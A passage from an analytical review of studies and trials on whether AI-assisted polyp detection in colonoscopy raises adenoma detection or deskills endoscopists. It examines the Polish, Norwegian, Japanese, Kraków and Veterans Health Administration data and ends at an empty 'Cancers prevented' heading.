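In December 2025 the journal printed letters about the study and a reply from Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori. In one letter, van de Sande and colleagues propose skill reallocation, in which endoscopists shift effort from watching for polyps to other parts of the examination. They contrast this slow change with automation bias, which they describe as a sudden failure of judgement at the bedside. On this view, a lower unaided ADR is a drawback of a sensible division of labour.

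They go too far in concluding that the Polish study shows reallocation "already happening". The study didn't measure how well endoscopists exposed the lining or chose which lesions to remove, so it can't show that they had improved at either. The ADR on AI days even suggests the opposite. If endoscopists had left the watching to the software and become better at exposing the lining, ADR should have been higher than before, but it was lower. Reallocation could still have occurred if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if its benefits were in something ADR doesn't measure, such as better decisions about treatment.

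In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori discuss their result alongside research on over-reliance, which they believe can weaken critical thinking. They also mention psychological techniques that might restore it, such as making people think through a decision before they accept advice. They treat reduced performance as something to confirm and, if it proves genuine, mitigate. They do not directly address reallocation.

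In their letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel express concern about serrated lesions, which are easily overlooked. They argue that endoscopists who wait for the software's cues may miss the lesions it fails to recognise. They also point out that current systems do not warn endoscopists who expose too little of the lining or withdraw too fast.

The Polish study could not test the concern about serrated lesions. Budzyń and colleagues excluded sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, from their ADR to match the definition in earlier research that linked ADR to interval cancer. They acknowledge this as a limitation, because a Dutch study has since linked the detection of these lesions to later cancer too. In their reply, they agree that deskilling might be more pronounced if serrated lesions were included, since finding them takes more mental effort, and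 they call for trials. This is plausible, but if the software rarely marks serrated lesions, endoscopists have to keep looking for them without help even when they use AI, and might keep the skill.

In a letter, Kyle Lam raised the possible influence of AI on less experienced endoscopists. The authors replied that this was important for training but that evidence, including their own, was scarce. The study's 19 participants were highly experienced, so it can't show whether beginners are more or less vulnerable.

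Correspondents had also asked whether withholding AI puts patients and doctors at a disadvantage. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori gave no firm answer. They noted that several randomised trials had found benefits from AI while many observational studies had not.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI did cause the fall, it would be unclear whether the endoscopists had lost an ability or had stopped using it fully on days without the software, because ADR doesn't measure what they could have found by trying harder.

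Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The 734 AI-assisted examinations in the analysis come to about 39 per endoscopist. Screening examinations and the excluded early cases would raise that number, but it would still be small compared with the more than 2,000 colonoscopies each endoscopist had performed. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had flown with automation for most of their careers, yet their instrument scanning was largely intact. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Osmani asked whether doctors could truly lose skill so fast, or whether they had changed their habits in a way that made them perform worse when the AI was off.

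The researchers' explanation emphasizes habit and effort more than lost ability, despite the word "deskilling" in their title. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a decision aid become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Romańczyk also described to Rogelberg a "Google Maps effect", in which endoscopists who had grown used to looking for the green box lacked a cue when it was gone, like drivers who no longer find the route themselves. That comparison is consistent with both lost ability and inattention, since a driver may have forgotten the route or may never have needed to pay attention to it.

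In the same GI & Hepatology News article, Bhuta argues that AI could erode polyp detection specifically only by making doctors pay less active attention, as a driver might in a car that steers itself. Attention can lapse within weeks and return within minutes, so such lapses would explain a decline over this short period better than the loss of an ability would. But on AI days, the AI's boxes should have partly made up for the lapses by drawing doctors' eyes back, and detection was below its old level on those days too.

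The on-off schedule may also have affected how hard the endoscopists tried, since the marks on the screen showed them each day whether the AI was running. Someone who has come to see the software as the better way to work may put in less effort on a day without it. Or they may try harder because they don't have the AI as a backup, in which case the study would have understated a loss of skill. Neither effect can be confirmed or ruled out without withdrawal times or recordings of the examinations. Romańczyk told Rogelberg that the team had not expected the result and so had collected no data on why it happened.

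Testing skill separately would require keeping effort equal. Endoscopists could search video clips with known polyps before they first use AI, then search similar clips some months later. If their scores held steady but their ADR in the clinic had dropped, effort or habit would be a likelier cause than lost skill. The timing of any recovery would also help distinguish habit from lost skill, because a habit of waiting for prompts should fade faster than a lost skill returns.

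The Polish team could not follow the endoscopists for long enough to find out whether detection would have returned to its old level. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the patients referred to the centres had changed, which prevented further comparison. Pedersen and colleagues later included a period after the removal of AI in their Norwegian study.

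## Other studies of endoscopists before, during and after AI use

Endoscopists in the Polish study worked without the AI software on some days and with it on others, whereas Pedersen and colleagues in Norway removed the software altogether and kept counting polyps. Zhou's appraisal of the Polish study called for this kind of prospective before-and-after comparison, although the Norwegian study began years before she wrote. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so their different results do not reflect a dispute between opposing research groups.

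### Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists

Pedersen and colleagues studied seven inexperienced and six experienced endoscopists during their ordinary outpatient work between November 2021 and June 2025, in three phases: without CADe, with it, and without it again. The inexperienced endoscopists had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the experienced ones more than 1,000. They worked at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice, and each aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. The study excluded patients with a positive stool test from the national screening programme, and 60% of the 5,013 examinations were for symptoms.

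The researchers hypothesized that endoscopists would learn from CADe, so that detection would rise with it and stay up after its removal. The table shows PDR-5, the detection rate for polyps of 5 mm or more, in each phase.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

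The inexperienced endoscopists found more with CADe, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for differences between patients. All seven had a higher detection rate with CADe than before it, and all seven rates fell after it was removed. The experienced group showed no measurable gain. After CADe was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before CADe.

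The inexperienced group probably kept almost none of its gain, although the figure of 36.3% suggests that it kept more than half. Three of its seven endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and all three had started below the group's average. With those three largely absent, the group's rate would have risen to 35.8% even if every endoscopist had kept their original rate. The study's odds ratio for this comparison, which accounts for who performed each examination, is 1.03, or practically no change.

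Pedersen and colleagues also classify each endoscopist individually. They label three of the inexperienced endoscopists "deskilled", two unchanged and two "upskilled", while the experienced group splits evenly, with three deskilled and three upskilled. These labels are too strong for such small numbers. One endoscopist labelled deskilled fell from 22.9% to 17.6%, but the later figure is three patients out of 17, and a fourth patient with a polyp would have erased the decline. If nobody's skill had changed, chance would produce a roughly even split between risers and fallers. The same split would appear if a few people had lost skill and a few had gained it.

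### What the Norwegian result leaves open

For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio after AI was removed was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in PDR-5 from 28.3% to about 23%, a relative drop of 18%, which is close to the 21% drop in ADR in Poland. The results make a very large loss unlikely but don't rule out one almost as large as the Polish one. For the inexperienced group, the interval of 0.79 to 1.34 is compatible with anything between a fall in PDR-5 to about 27% and a rise to about 39%.

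The planned sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, but by a standard calculation this holds only for the two groups combined. With the examinations actually done, the comparison of the first and last phases had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a true five-point change among experienced endoscopists and about a 40% chance among inexperienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the last phase may have been too small for the inexperienced group. Although their evidence is weakest for this group, they conclude that the result counts against lasting harm "at least for nonexperienced endoscopists".

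Neither odds ratio for the period after removal is adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers put a variable into their adjusted model only if it showed at least a hint of an effect by itself, and the change from the first phase to the last did not. The lack of adjustment matters most for the inexperienced group. The median age of its patients rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom polyps were less common, fell from 26% to 15%. Both shifts should have raised detection. In the study's own model, each extra five years of age raised the odds of finding a polyp by 18%, so the age difference alone may have raised the detection rate by one to four percentage points. A comparison of similar patients might have shown these endoscopists slightly below their starting rate. For the experienced group, the differences between patients probably lowered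 detection, because these endoscopists saw fewer patients returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer, and such patients have polyps about twice as often as others.

All the endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, so the software's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed over the period. On average, the inexperienced group's last-phase examinations came 17 months after their first-phase ones. Endoscopists at that stage might improve with practice over that time, which could hide an equal loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem, but they also cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after the first 300 colonoscopies, which suggests that there may not have been much improvement to hide a loss.

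The study's long time span also makes it a poor test for brief effects. The average examination after CADe was removed took place about four months later than the average examination with CADe for experienced endoscopists, and six months later for inexperienced ones. If endoscopists kept waiting for the CADe boxes to appear during their first two or three weeks without them, this would affect only a small part of the last phase.

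The choice of measure may matter more than any of this, because a decline in detection confined to polyps under 5 mm would not change PDR-5. If 28 of 100 patients have an adenoma of at least 5 mm and another 12 have a single smaller one, an endoscopist who finds them all has an ADR of 40% and a PDR-5 of 28%. If the endoscopist then starts missing half of the small ones, ADR falls to 34%, a drop as large as the one in Poland, while PDR-5 stays at 28%.

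PDR-5 leaves out small polyps, which are the easiest to miss and so are where a decline in attention should show first. Pedersen and colleagues defend the measure on the ground that larger polyps are the ones that matter, and a loss confined to tiny polyps would do patients less harm. PDR-5 also depends on estimates of polyp size, which may be wrong. The inexperienced group had a higher PDR-5 than the experienced group in every phase, and the researchers suspect that its members either looked more carefully or overestimated the size of the polyps they found. PDR-5 is broader than the Polish measure in that it counts sessile serrated lesions, which Budzyń and colleagues left out.

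### Three years in Yokohama

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed far more endoscopists. It took place at a single hospital, Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital, which had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. Staff distributed patients evenly between the rooms, but not at random. The same endoscopists, 53 according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), worked both with and without the software throughout.

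The researchers excluded 13,245 of 18,962 patients, including those with known polyps, inflammatory bowel disease or earlier bowel surgery, and those examined by a novice. They used propensity-score matching to form two groups of 2,356 from the remaining 5,717, pairing patients whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to be examined in a room with CADe. They also classed endoscopists as high detectors if their ADR was 25% or above before the software arrived, and as low detectors otherwise.

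Okumura and colleagues tracked the trend in ADR, their main outcome, with a cumulative sum. In a common version of this method, a running score goes up when the endoscopist finds an adenoma and down when they don't, so the slope of the line shows whether recent results are better or worse than a reference rate. Both high and low detectors improved with CADe. High detectors also improved without it over the three years, while low detectors showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

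Regression to the mean should have lowered the high detectors' later results, which makes their improvement more persuasive. It should also have raised the low detectors' results, so the lack of change in that group could hide a small loss. The size of both effects depends on how many examinations the original classification used.

Still, every endoscopist had access to CADe, so it is unclear how the high detectors would have developed without it. Pedersen and colleagues make this criticism, noting that endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over three years. The analysis also included only about 44 unaided colonoscopies per endoscopist, little more than one a month, which is too few to track individuals. A gradual trend over three years could hide a dip in the first three months, the period the Polish study covered.

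An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also gives reasons for caution: the study took place at one centre, did not include beginners, and had developers of CADe systems among its researchers. The editorial wrongly describes the Polish decline as occurring after CADe was withdrawn and as greatest among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish centres never withdrew the software, and every endoscopist there had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

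### A dispute over missed cancers

In the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East accept that deskilling may be less of a problem with continuous exposure, at least in Japan, but they see a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data. Endoscopists found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over, more high-grade dysplasia (cells that look close to cancerous) and more invasive cancer in the rooms without CADe. Henry and East suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, using CADe could cause harm even if endoscopists' skills were intact.

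In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reports 72 high-grade adenomas with CADe and 79 without, and 16 invasive cancers with CADe and 31 without. They consider these numbers small and attribute the gap to differences between the patients that the matching did not capture. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and a CADe box around something else is unlikely to make an endoscopist overlook a growth of that size. The overall rate of advanced growths did not differ significantly, at 4.1% with CADe and 4.7% without.

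Neither side mentions that the counts also undermine part of the letter. The reply puts high-grade adenomas at 3.0% with CADe and 4.6% without, but 72 and 79 cases in two groups of 2,356 patients each would be 3.1% and 3.4%, which are nearly equal. The published percentages fit totals of about 2,400 and 1,720, so they are probably shares of all the growths that endoscopists found. A tool that finds many extra small polyps lowers that share even if endoscopists miss no dangerous ones.

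The difference in cancers, 16 against 31, remains. If each cancer was in a different patient, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in about three or four of every 100 such comparisons, far more often than the published p value of 0.001 implies. The patients were not randomly assigned, so those in the rooms without CADe may have had more cancers to begin with, which is at least as likely an explanation as distraction. The cancer figures are worth checking in other data, but they do not show that CADe made anyone miss a cancer.

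### Trainees who learn with AI

Neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study tests what happens to people who learn with the software from the start. Theorists have warned that people who learn this way may never learn to find polyps on their own. The inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and the Japanese team excluded novices.

The closest evidence comes from Kraków and points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists, three trained with ENDO-AID, the system used in the Polish study, and three trained without AI. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 independent examinations without AI.

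| First 3,000 unaided colonoscopies per group | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with at least one sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The AI-trained endoscopists did better on the first two measures, but the difference in advanced adenomas could be due to chance. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the lining more thoroughly. The longer withdrawal time would fit this explanation, although the time was missing for 38% of examinations.

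The published confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if each of 6,000 patients were a separate test of the training, but only six endoscopists were trained. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%, so two randomly chosen groups of three could easily differ by five points. Even if all three AI-trained endoscopists had outperformed all three others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The trainees also had different mentors, and nobody recorded their ADR during training. The researchers excluded later examinations with CADe, which implies that at least some of the endoscopists kept using it between the examinations analysed. The study therefore does not show how AI-trained doctors perform after a long period without the tool.

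Randomised trials have not yet shown whether using AI changes how well endoscopists perform without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials and found an ADR about seven percentage points higher with CADe on. None of the five tested the endoscopists in a later period without AI. In one of them, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, 2023), six trainees missed fewer adenomas with the software as they did more cases. The researchers call the results learning curves, but the curves compare examinations with the tool on and off, so they can't show what the trainees had learned to do without it.

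Altal and colleagues call the effect of CADe on later independent competence the most important unanswered question in this research. They propose randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without CADe, then testing them all during a fixed period without it. The tests would cover unaided ADR, serrated lesions, withdrawal technique, exposure of the lining and reactions to false alarms. The design closely resembles the experiment that Macnamara and colleagues imagined in 2024, and would directly test their prediction of worse unaided performance.

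### Why the results might differ

Sánchez searched for direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. The other studies address the same question less directly or with weaker measures, and their designs differ in several ways.

| Study | Endoscopists | Outcome | Exposure to AI | AI during the unaided period | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | ADR | About 3 months | On or off by day | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
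| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 with over 1,000 colonoscopies | PDR-5 | Mean of 181 examinations | Removed entirely | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | PDR-5 | Mean of 93 examinations | Removed entirely | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53, no novices | Trend in ADR | Up to 3 years | On or off by room | Rose among high detectors, no significant change among low detectors |
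| Orzeszko and colleagues, Poland | 6 newly trained, 3 of them with AI | ADR | At least 500 training examinations | Off in the examinations analysed | 35.5% with AI training, 30.3% without |

No study has varied one of these features while holding the rest constant, so every explanation of the disagreement is an inference. Pedersen and colleagues favour the difference between alternating work with and without CADe and removing it altogether. They reason that regular use on other days affects unaided work more than past use does, and that any loss may fade once the software is gone. This is plausible if the loss comes from a habit of waiting for prompts. But the endoscopists in Yokohama also alternated, for three years, and their unaided detection did not fall. Alternation can't be the whole explanation unless their detection fell early and then recovered, or switching between rooms affects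 people differently from switching between days.

A second possibility is that the endoscopists depended on the software to different degrees. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it and made little use of it. An endoscopist who pays little attention to the software's boxes has no reason to get worse when they are gone. The inexperienced Norwegians did benefit from the boxes, so they are a better test of dependence, but their sample is smaller and less balanced.

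Differences in baseline skill do not explain why the results differ. In Poland, detection fell most at the centre and among the endoscopists with the highest starting rates, whereas in Yokohama the endoscopists who improved were those with high detection rates.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. The odds ratio for unaided detection was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 among experienced endoscopists in Norway. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in 14. The suspension of Poland's national screening programme that winter may also have contributed to the fall there, and Norway had no comparable suspension. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate for advanced adenomas held steady, which is consistent with their mainly missing small ones. If they did, the same loss could have occurred in Norway without changing PDR-5.

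The Norwegian records could help decide between these possibilities. The polyps went to pathologists anyway, so the team could calculate ADR for all three phases, including adenomas under 5 mm, and plot it by week after AI was removed. A dip in detection of small adenomas that faded over the first weeks would support a temporary habit. A steady rate would make it more likely that something other than AI lowered detection in Poland.

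## Randomised trials and large deployments in colonoscopy

An endoscopist who relies too much on CADe can still find more polyps with it than without it, because the software may catch more polyps than the endoscopist misses through inattention. Trials that compare colonoscopies with and without CADe measure this net effect. A weakness of most of these trials is that endoscopists in the comparison group often use CADe on other patients.

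### The pooled trials

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* is a network meta-analysis of 48 randomised trials involving 38,986 patients. This method ranks devices that have not been tested against each other by comparing how each performed against ordinary colonoscopy. ENDO-AID, the system in the Polish study, raised ADR by 26% in relative terms (95% credible interval 14 to 40%). Fujifilm's CAD EYE raised it by 18% (10 to 26%) and Medtronic's GI Genius by 15% (8 to 22%). The researchers had moderate confidence in these three results.

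*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that in an earlier meta-analysis of 44 trials, by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, ADR was 36.7% without CADe and 44.7% with it, and the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy rose from 0.78 to 0.98. With CADe, endoscopists found about 20 more adenomas per 100 patients, but they found at least one adenoma in only eight more patients. Many of the extra adenomas were probably in patients in whom the endoscopist would have found another one without CADe.

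In some of the 44 trials, each patient had two examinations in a row, the second to find what the first had missed. The miss rate was 35.3% without CADe and 16.1% with it. These figures probably overstate the difference because, in the usual design, patients whose first examination is unaided have their second with CADe. If CADe helps the second examination find more, the measured miss rate of the unaided first examination rises.

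Individual trials disagree about how much AI improves detection. In the COLO-DETECT trial, Colin Rees and colleagues tested GI Genius in 12 English hospitals, with funding from Medtronic (The Hospitalist, 2025). Spada and colleagues tested ENDO-AID in an Italian trial (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: A Systematic Review of Adenoma Versus Polyp Detection Rates*). Both trials found large gains. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found almost none. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) also found no large gain when they tested their own system, EndoMind, in Germany (*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*).

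| Trial | Patients analysed for ADR | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLO-DETECT, England | 1,966 | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| Spada and colleagues, Italy | 1,158 | 40.5% | 50.2% |
| Seven hospitals, Europe and Canada | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Lux and colleagues, Germany | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% |

The two trials without a clear gain are the smallest. By a simple calculation, the result from Europe and Canada is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about nine.

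In COLO-DETECT and the German trial, endoscopists knew whether they were using the software, so they may have tried harder with a new device or less hard without it. Blinding is possible, since Lux and colleagues cite an earlier double-blind trial. They also cite a meta-analysis of 43 trials that found a higher ADR with CADe but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low because of bias, inconsistency and unpublished results.

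### Small adenomas, advanced adenomas and serrated lesions

Most of the extra adenomas are small. Nabil Mansour, a gastroenterologist at Baylor College of Medicine, told The Hospitalist that most studies found the improvement mainly in polyps under 5 mm. The Taiwanese trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found a significant increase only among patients with a positive stool test, and this subgroup analysis was exploratory. Finding more adenomas also puts patients on more intensive follow-up schedules, even if the tiny ones would never have become cancer.

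The evidence on advanced adenomas is much more limited. Spada and colleagues found no difference. Altal and colleagues pooled three trials of less experienced endoscopists, who found advanced adenomas in 9.0% of patients with CADe and 9.3% without. The confidence interval runs from a 27% relative decrease to a 29% relative increase, which is too wide to show whether CADe raises or lowers detection.

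In the German trial, endoscopists found almost the same number of adenomas with and without CADe, but more of those found with CADe were small. They found 193 under 6 mm and 66 larger ones with CADe, and 162 and 98 without it. They also found fewer advanced adenomas with CADe (29 against 41). Henry and East worried about a similar pattern in the Japanese data, where they suspected that the software draws attention to trivial growths. However, the difference in advanced adenomas could easily be due to chance, and adenomas cluster in a few patients, which makes lesion counts less reliable than they look. The German endoscopists found more malignant polyps with CADe (five against one), whereas those in Yokohama had found more cancers in the rooms without it.

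An estimated 15 to 30% of colorectal cancers develop from serrated lesions, according to Saridakis and colleagues. The network meta-analysis suggests that ENDO-AID raises the detection rate of these lesions by 36% and GI Genius by 25%, though the interval for ENDO-AID starts at only 3%. The trial in Europe and Canada found no gain in adenomas but more serrated lesions per colonoscopy (0.30 against 0.19), a difference that barely reached significance. The German trial found 42 serrated lesions with CADe and 62 without. Pathologists also disagree about how to classify these polyps, and Saridakis and colleagues report that experts reclassify about 11% of supposedly harmless polyps as sessile serrated lesions.

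### The Veterans study

The largest randomised comparison so far took place in the US Veterans Health Administration. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, randomised facilities instead of patients. The selected facilities received GI Genius between October 2022 and February 2023. The researchers assigned each control facility a random date in place of a delivery date, so that they could compare both groups before and after. According to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, they excluded centres that had acquired such devices in other ways, which kept early adopters out of both groups.

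| Facilities | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with CADe (269 endoscopists) | 50.7% of 71,594 patients' examinations | 54.9% of 35,399 | +4.2 |
| 97 controls (547 endoscopists) | 51.8% of 151,792 | 51.1% of 75,415 | −0.7 |

The facilities with CADe gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the controls, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports this as a 22% higher likelihood of detecting an adenoma, but odds and likelihood differ substantially when the rate is near 50%. A 22% increase in the odds raises a rate of 50% to 55%, a relative increase of about 10%.

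That is somewhat less than the 15% the network meta-analysis gives for the same device, though the two ranges overlap. The Veterans study measured the effect of having the device in the room, whether or not anyone switched it on. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at the facilities with CADe, about three-quarters reported using it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Since some examinations were done without it, the effect in those where it ran was probably larger than 4.9 points.

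Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected CADe to help weaker endoscopists more, but ADR rose by a similar amount in all five groups the researchers had formed by earlier ADR. Among endoscopists whose ADR started below 40%, 55% reached 40% at facilities with CADe, compared with 20% at control facilities. Some low detectors therefore improve, or have better luck, without the software.

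Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% of surveyed users perceived no effect on their adenoma detection rate. AI may have had no effect for some of them, but an endoscopist can hardly notice finding an adenoma in one more patient out of every 20.

Facilities with CADe did not detect more serrated lesions after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. This is stronger evidence than any of the small trials provides. If endoscopists find these lesions in around 6% of patients, a relative gain of a quarter would be 1.5 percentage points, which would almost certainly have shown in a study of this size. The rate of cancers found at colonoscopy did not differ either. The study had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas, so it can't show whether the additional adenomas were mostly tiny.

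### Studies that found no gain

Lux and colleagues ran their trial in five private practices, the setting for most screening colonoscopies in Germany. The ten examiners had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies. The software ran during every examination but displayed its boxes only for patients in the CADe group. ADR was 1.6 percentage points higher in that group (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 7.7).

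The German result is therefore consistent with the Veterans study, since a true gain of 4.9 points lies well inside this interval. Lux and colleagues had planned for a gain of nine points from a baseline of 25%, and they lost one centre with 200 patients because of mismatched records. They estimate that confirming an effect as small as the one they observed would take more than 6,000 patients per group. Their trial is evidence against a gain as large as the one in Italy, at least for this system and for very experienced examiners.

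They also report that CADe seemed to help examiners with low detection rates most, with a gain of 5.9 points, although this was not significant. They sorted the examiners by their ADR in the trial's control group, so regression to the mean alone could make the low detectors appear to improve with CADe. Dominitz and colleagues found similar gains at every level. Their finding is more reliable because they sorted endoscopists by their rates before the devices arrived and had controls.

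In 2022 Stanford tried GI Genius for three months at its largest outpatient unit, with five other units as controls. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, report that ADR was 41.8% before the trial period and 40.1% during it, although endoscopists switched the software on in 97% of eligible colonoscopies. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team compared this change with the change at the other units and found an odds ratio of 1.14 (interval 0.83 to 1.56). Despite the article's title, this interval is compatible with the benefit in the Veterans study, and also with a moderate loss.

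Ladabaum and colleagues at Stanford suggest how endoscopists' behaviour might have cancelled out the software's help. Some may have dismissed correct boxes, or ignored suspicious spots because no box appeared. Their greatest concern is that endoscopists might unknowingly have exposed the bowel lining less carefully out of a "false sense of comfort", which would be automation complacency. Endoscopists in randomised trials know that researchers are testing the device, so they may instead look more carefully than usual. The Stanford team did not measure exposure of the lining, so these are only possible explanations.

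Wei, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy in real-world clinical practice*, pooled non-randomised studies of routine use. Lux and colleagues summarise the result as a gain in ADR of less than 1%, statistically significant but not necessarily important to patients. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* found a larger gain at a rural medical centre, where ADR rose from 30.1% to 35.8%. Only three endoscopists took part, none of them a gastroenterologist, and the study had no control group to show what would have happened without CADe.

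In non-randomised studies, doctors may switch the software on for patients they find difficult, or a hospital may make other changes when it buys the software. The Veterans study randomly assigned its use among hundreds of endoscopists in ordinary practice, so it deserves more weight than the studies that found no benefit. It also suggests that the software brings a smaller gain in routine practice than in the average trial.

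### The argument about control groups

Most trials randomise patients rather than doctors, so the same endoscopist uses CADe for some patients and not others. Budzyń and colleagues argue that exposure to AI may make endoscopists worse at unaided examinations. The control group's results would then be worse than under standard care, making the AI look more effective than it is.

In the study's data, the adenoma detection rate on days with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on days without AI in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software was introduced. A trial run in those months would have shown the 2.9-point gain but not the fall from the earlier rate.

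The first comparison estimates how much the boxes help an endoscopist who already uses AI, and the second estimates how much a hospital gains by adopting it. Suppose that endoscopists find adenomas in 35% of patients before they have ever used CADe. After some months of use, they find them in 32% with the boxes off and 38% with the boxes on. A trial at that point would correctly show a six-point gain from switching the software on, but the hospital's detection rate would be only three points higher than before it adopted CADe.

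The argument is logically sound, but the Polish data support it only weakly because neither difference was statistically significant. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the 3.1-point loss was not caused by exposure, and the 2.9 points are a fair estimate of the benefit.

Other trials allow a rough check, because control groups should do worse than expected if exposure lowered their results. In a German trial by Lux and colleagues, the control group's ADR was 32.9%, well above the 25% they had assumed from earlier data. This is only mild counterevidence, because they did not know the examiners' own earlier rates, and doctors may try harder when someone is recording them.

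The gap between the groups should also widen during a trial, as the endoscopists' exposure grows. Lux and colleagues mention an American trial in a Hispanic population in which ADR was significantly higher with CADe in the first half. A slow loss of skill would not easily explain such an early advantage. Researchers who have run trials could test the prediction properly by plotting each endoscopist's unaided ADR against the number of AI examinations they had done by then.

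Designs differ in how far they are open to the problem.

| Design | Who performs the unaided examinations | Can AI exposure lower the comparison rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or days randomised (German trial, Polish centres) | The same endoscopists, in between AI examinations | Yes |
| Two examinations in a row | Usually endoscopists who also use AI in the trial | Yes |
| Before and after, no controls (rural medical centre) | The same endoscopists, before they first use AI | No, but any other change over time looks like an effect of AI |
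| Some units with AI, others without (Stanford) | Endoscopists at units without AI, and all of them beforehand | Only if some work at both kinds of unit |
| Facilities randomised (Veterans study) | Endoscopists at facilities without AI, and all of them beforehand | Only if some use AI elsewhere |

The Veterans study is therefore the best available test. If the benefit in trials came entirely from weakened control groups, detection rates at facilities that received CADe would not have risen. They rose by 4.2 points, while rates among the controls, most of whom presumably had no exposure to CADe, stayed nearly level. At least in that system, adopting CADe increased detection overall, even after accounting for any harm to endoscopists' own searching while it was on.

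The gain was smaller than the eight points in the meta-analysis of 44 trials. Weakened control groups, partial use of the device, and harder effort by endoscopists in trials could each account for part of the difference. Nothing published so far separates these explanations.

The same study does not show whether CADe causes deskilling, as Dominitz and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody measured the endoscopists at CADe facilities with the software off. Their unaided ADR could have fallen from 50% to 45%, for example, without changing the 54.9% the study recorded. A quarter of the endoscopists surveyed worried about over-reliance. According to Calafiore, an editorial accompanying the study warned that the software could hide trainees' lack of skill until they work without it.

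This will be harder to measure in the same system once every unit has the software, because there will be no unexposed colleagues to serve as controls. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the Veterans Health Administration had used the results to justify buying devices for all its facilities, which have about 155 endoscopy units and perform some 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

### Cancers prevented

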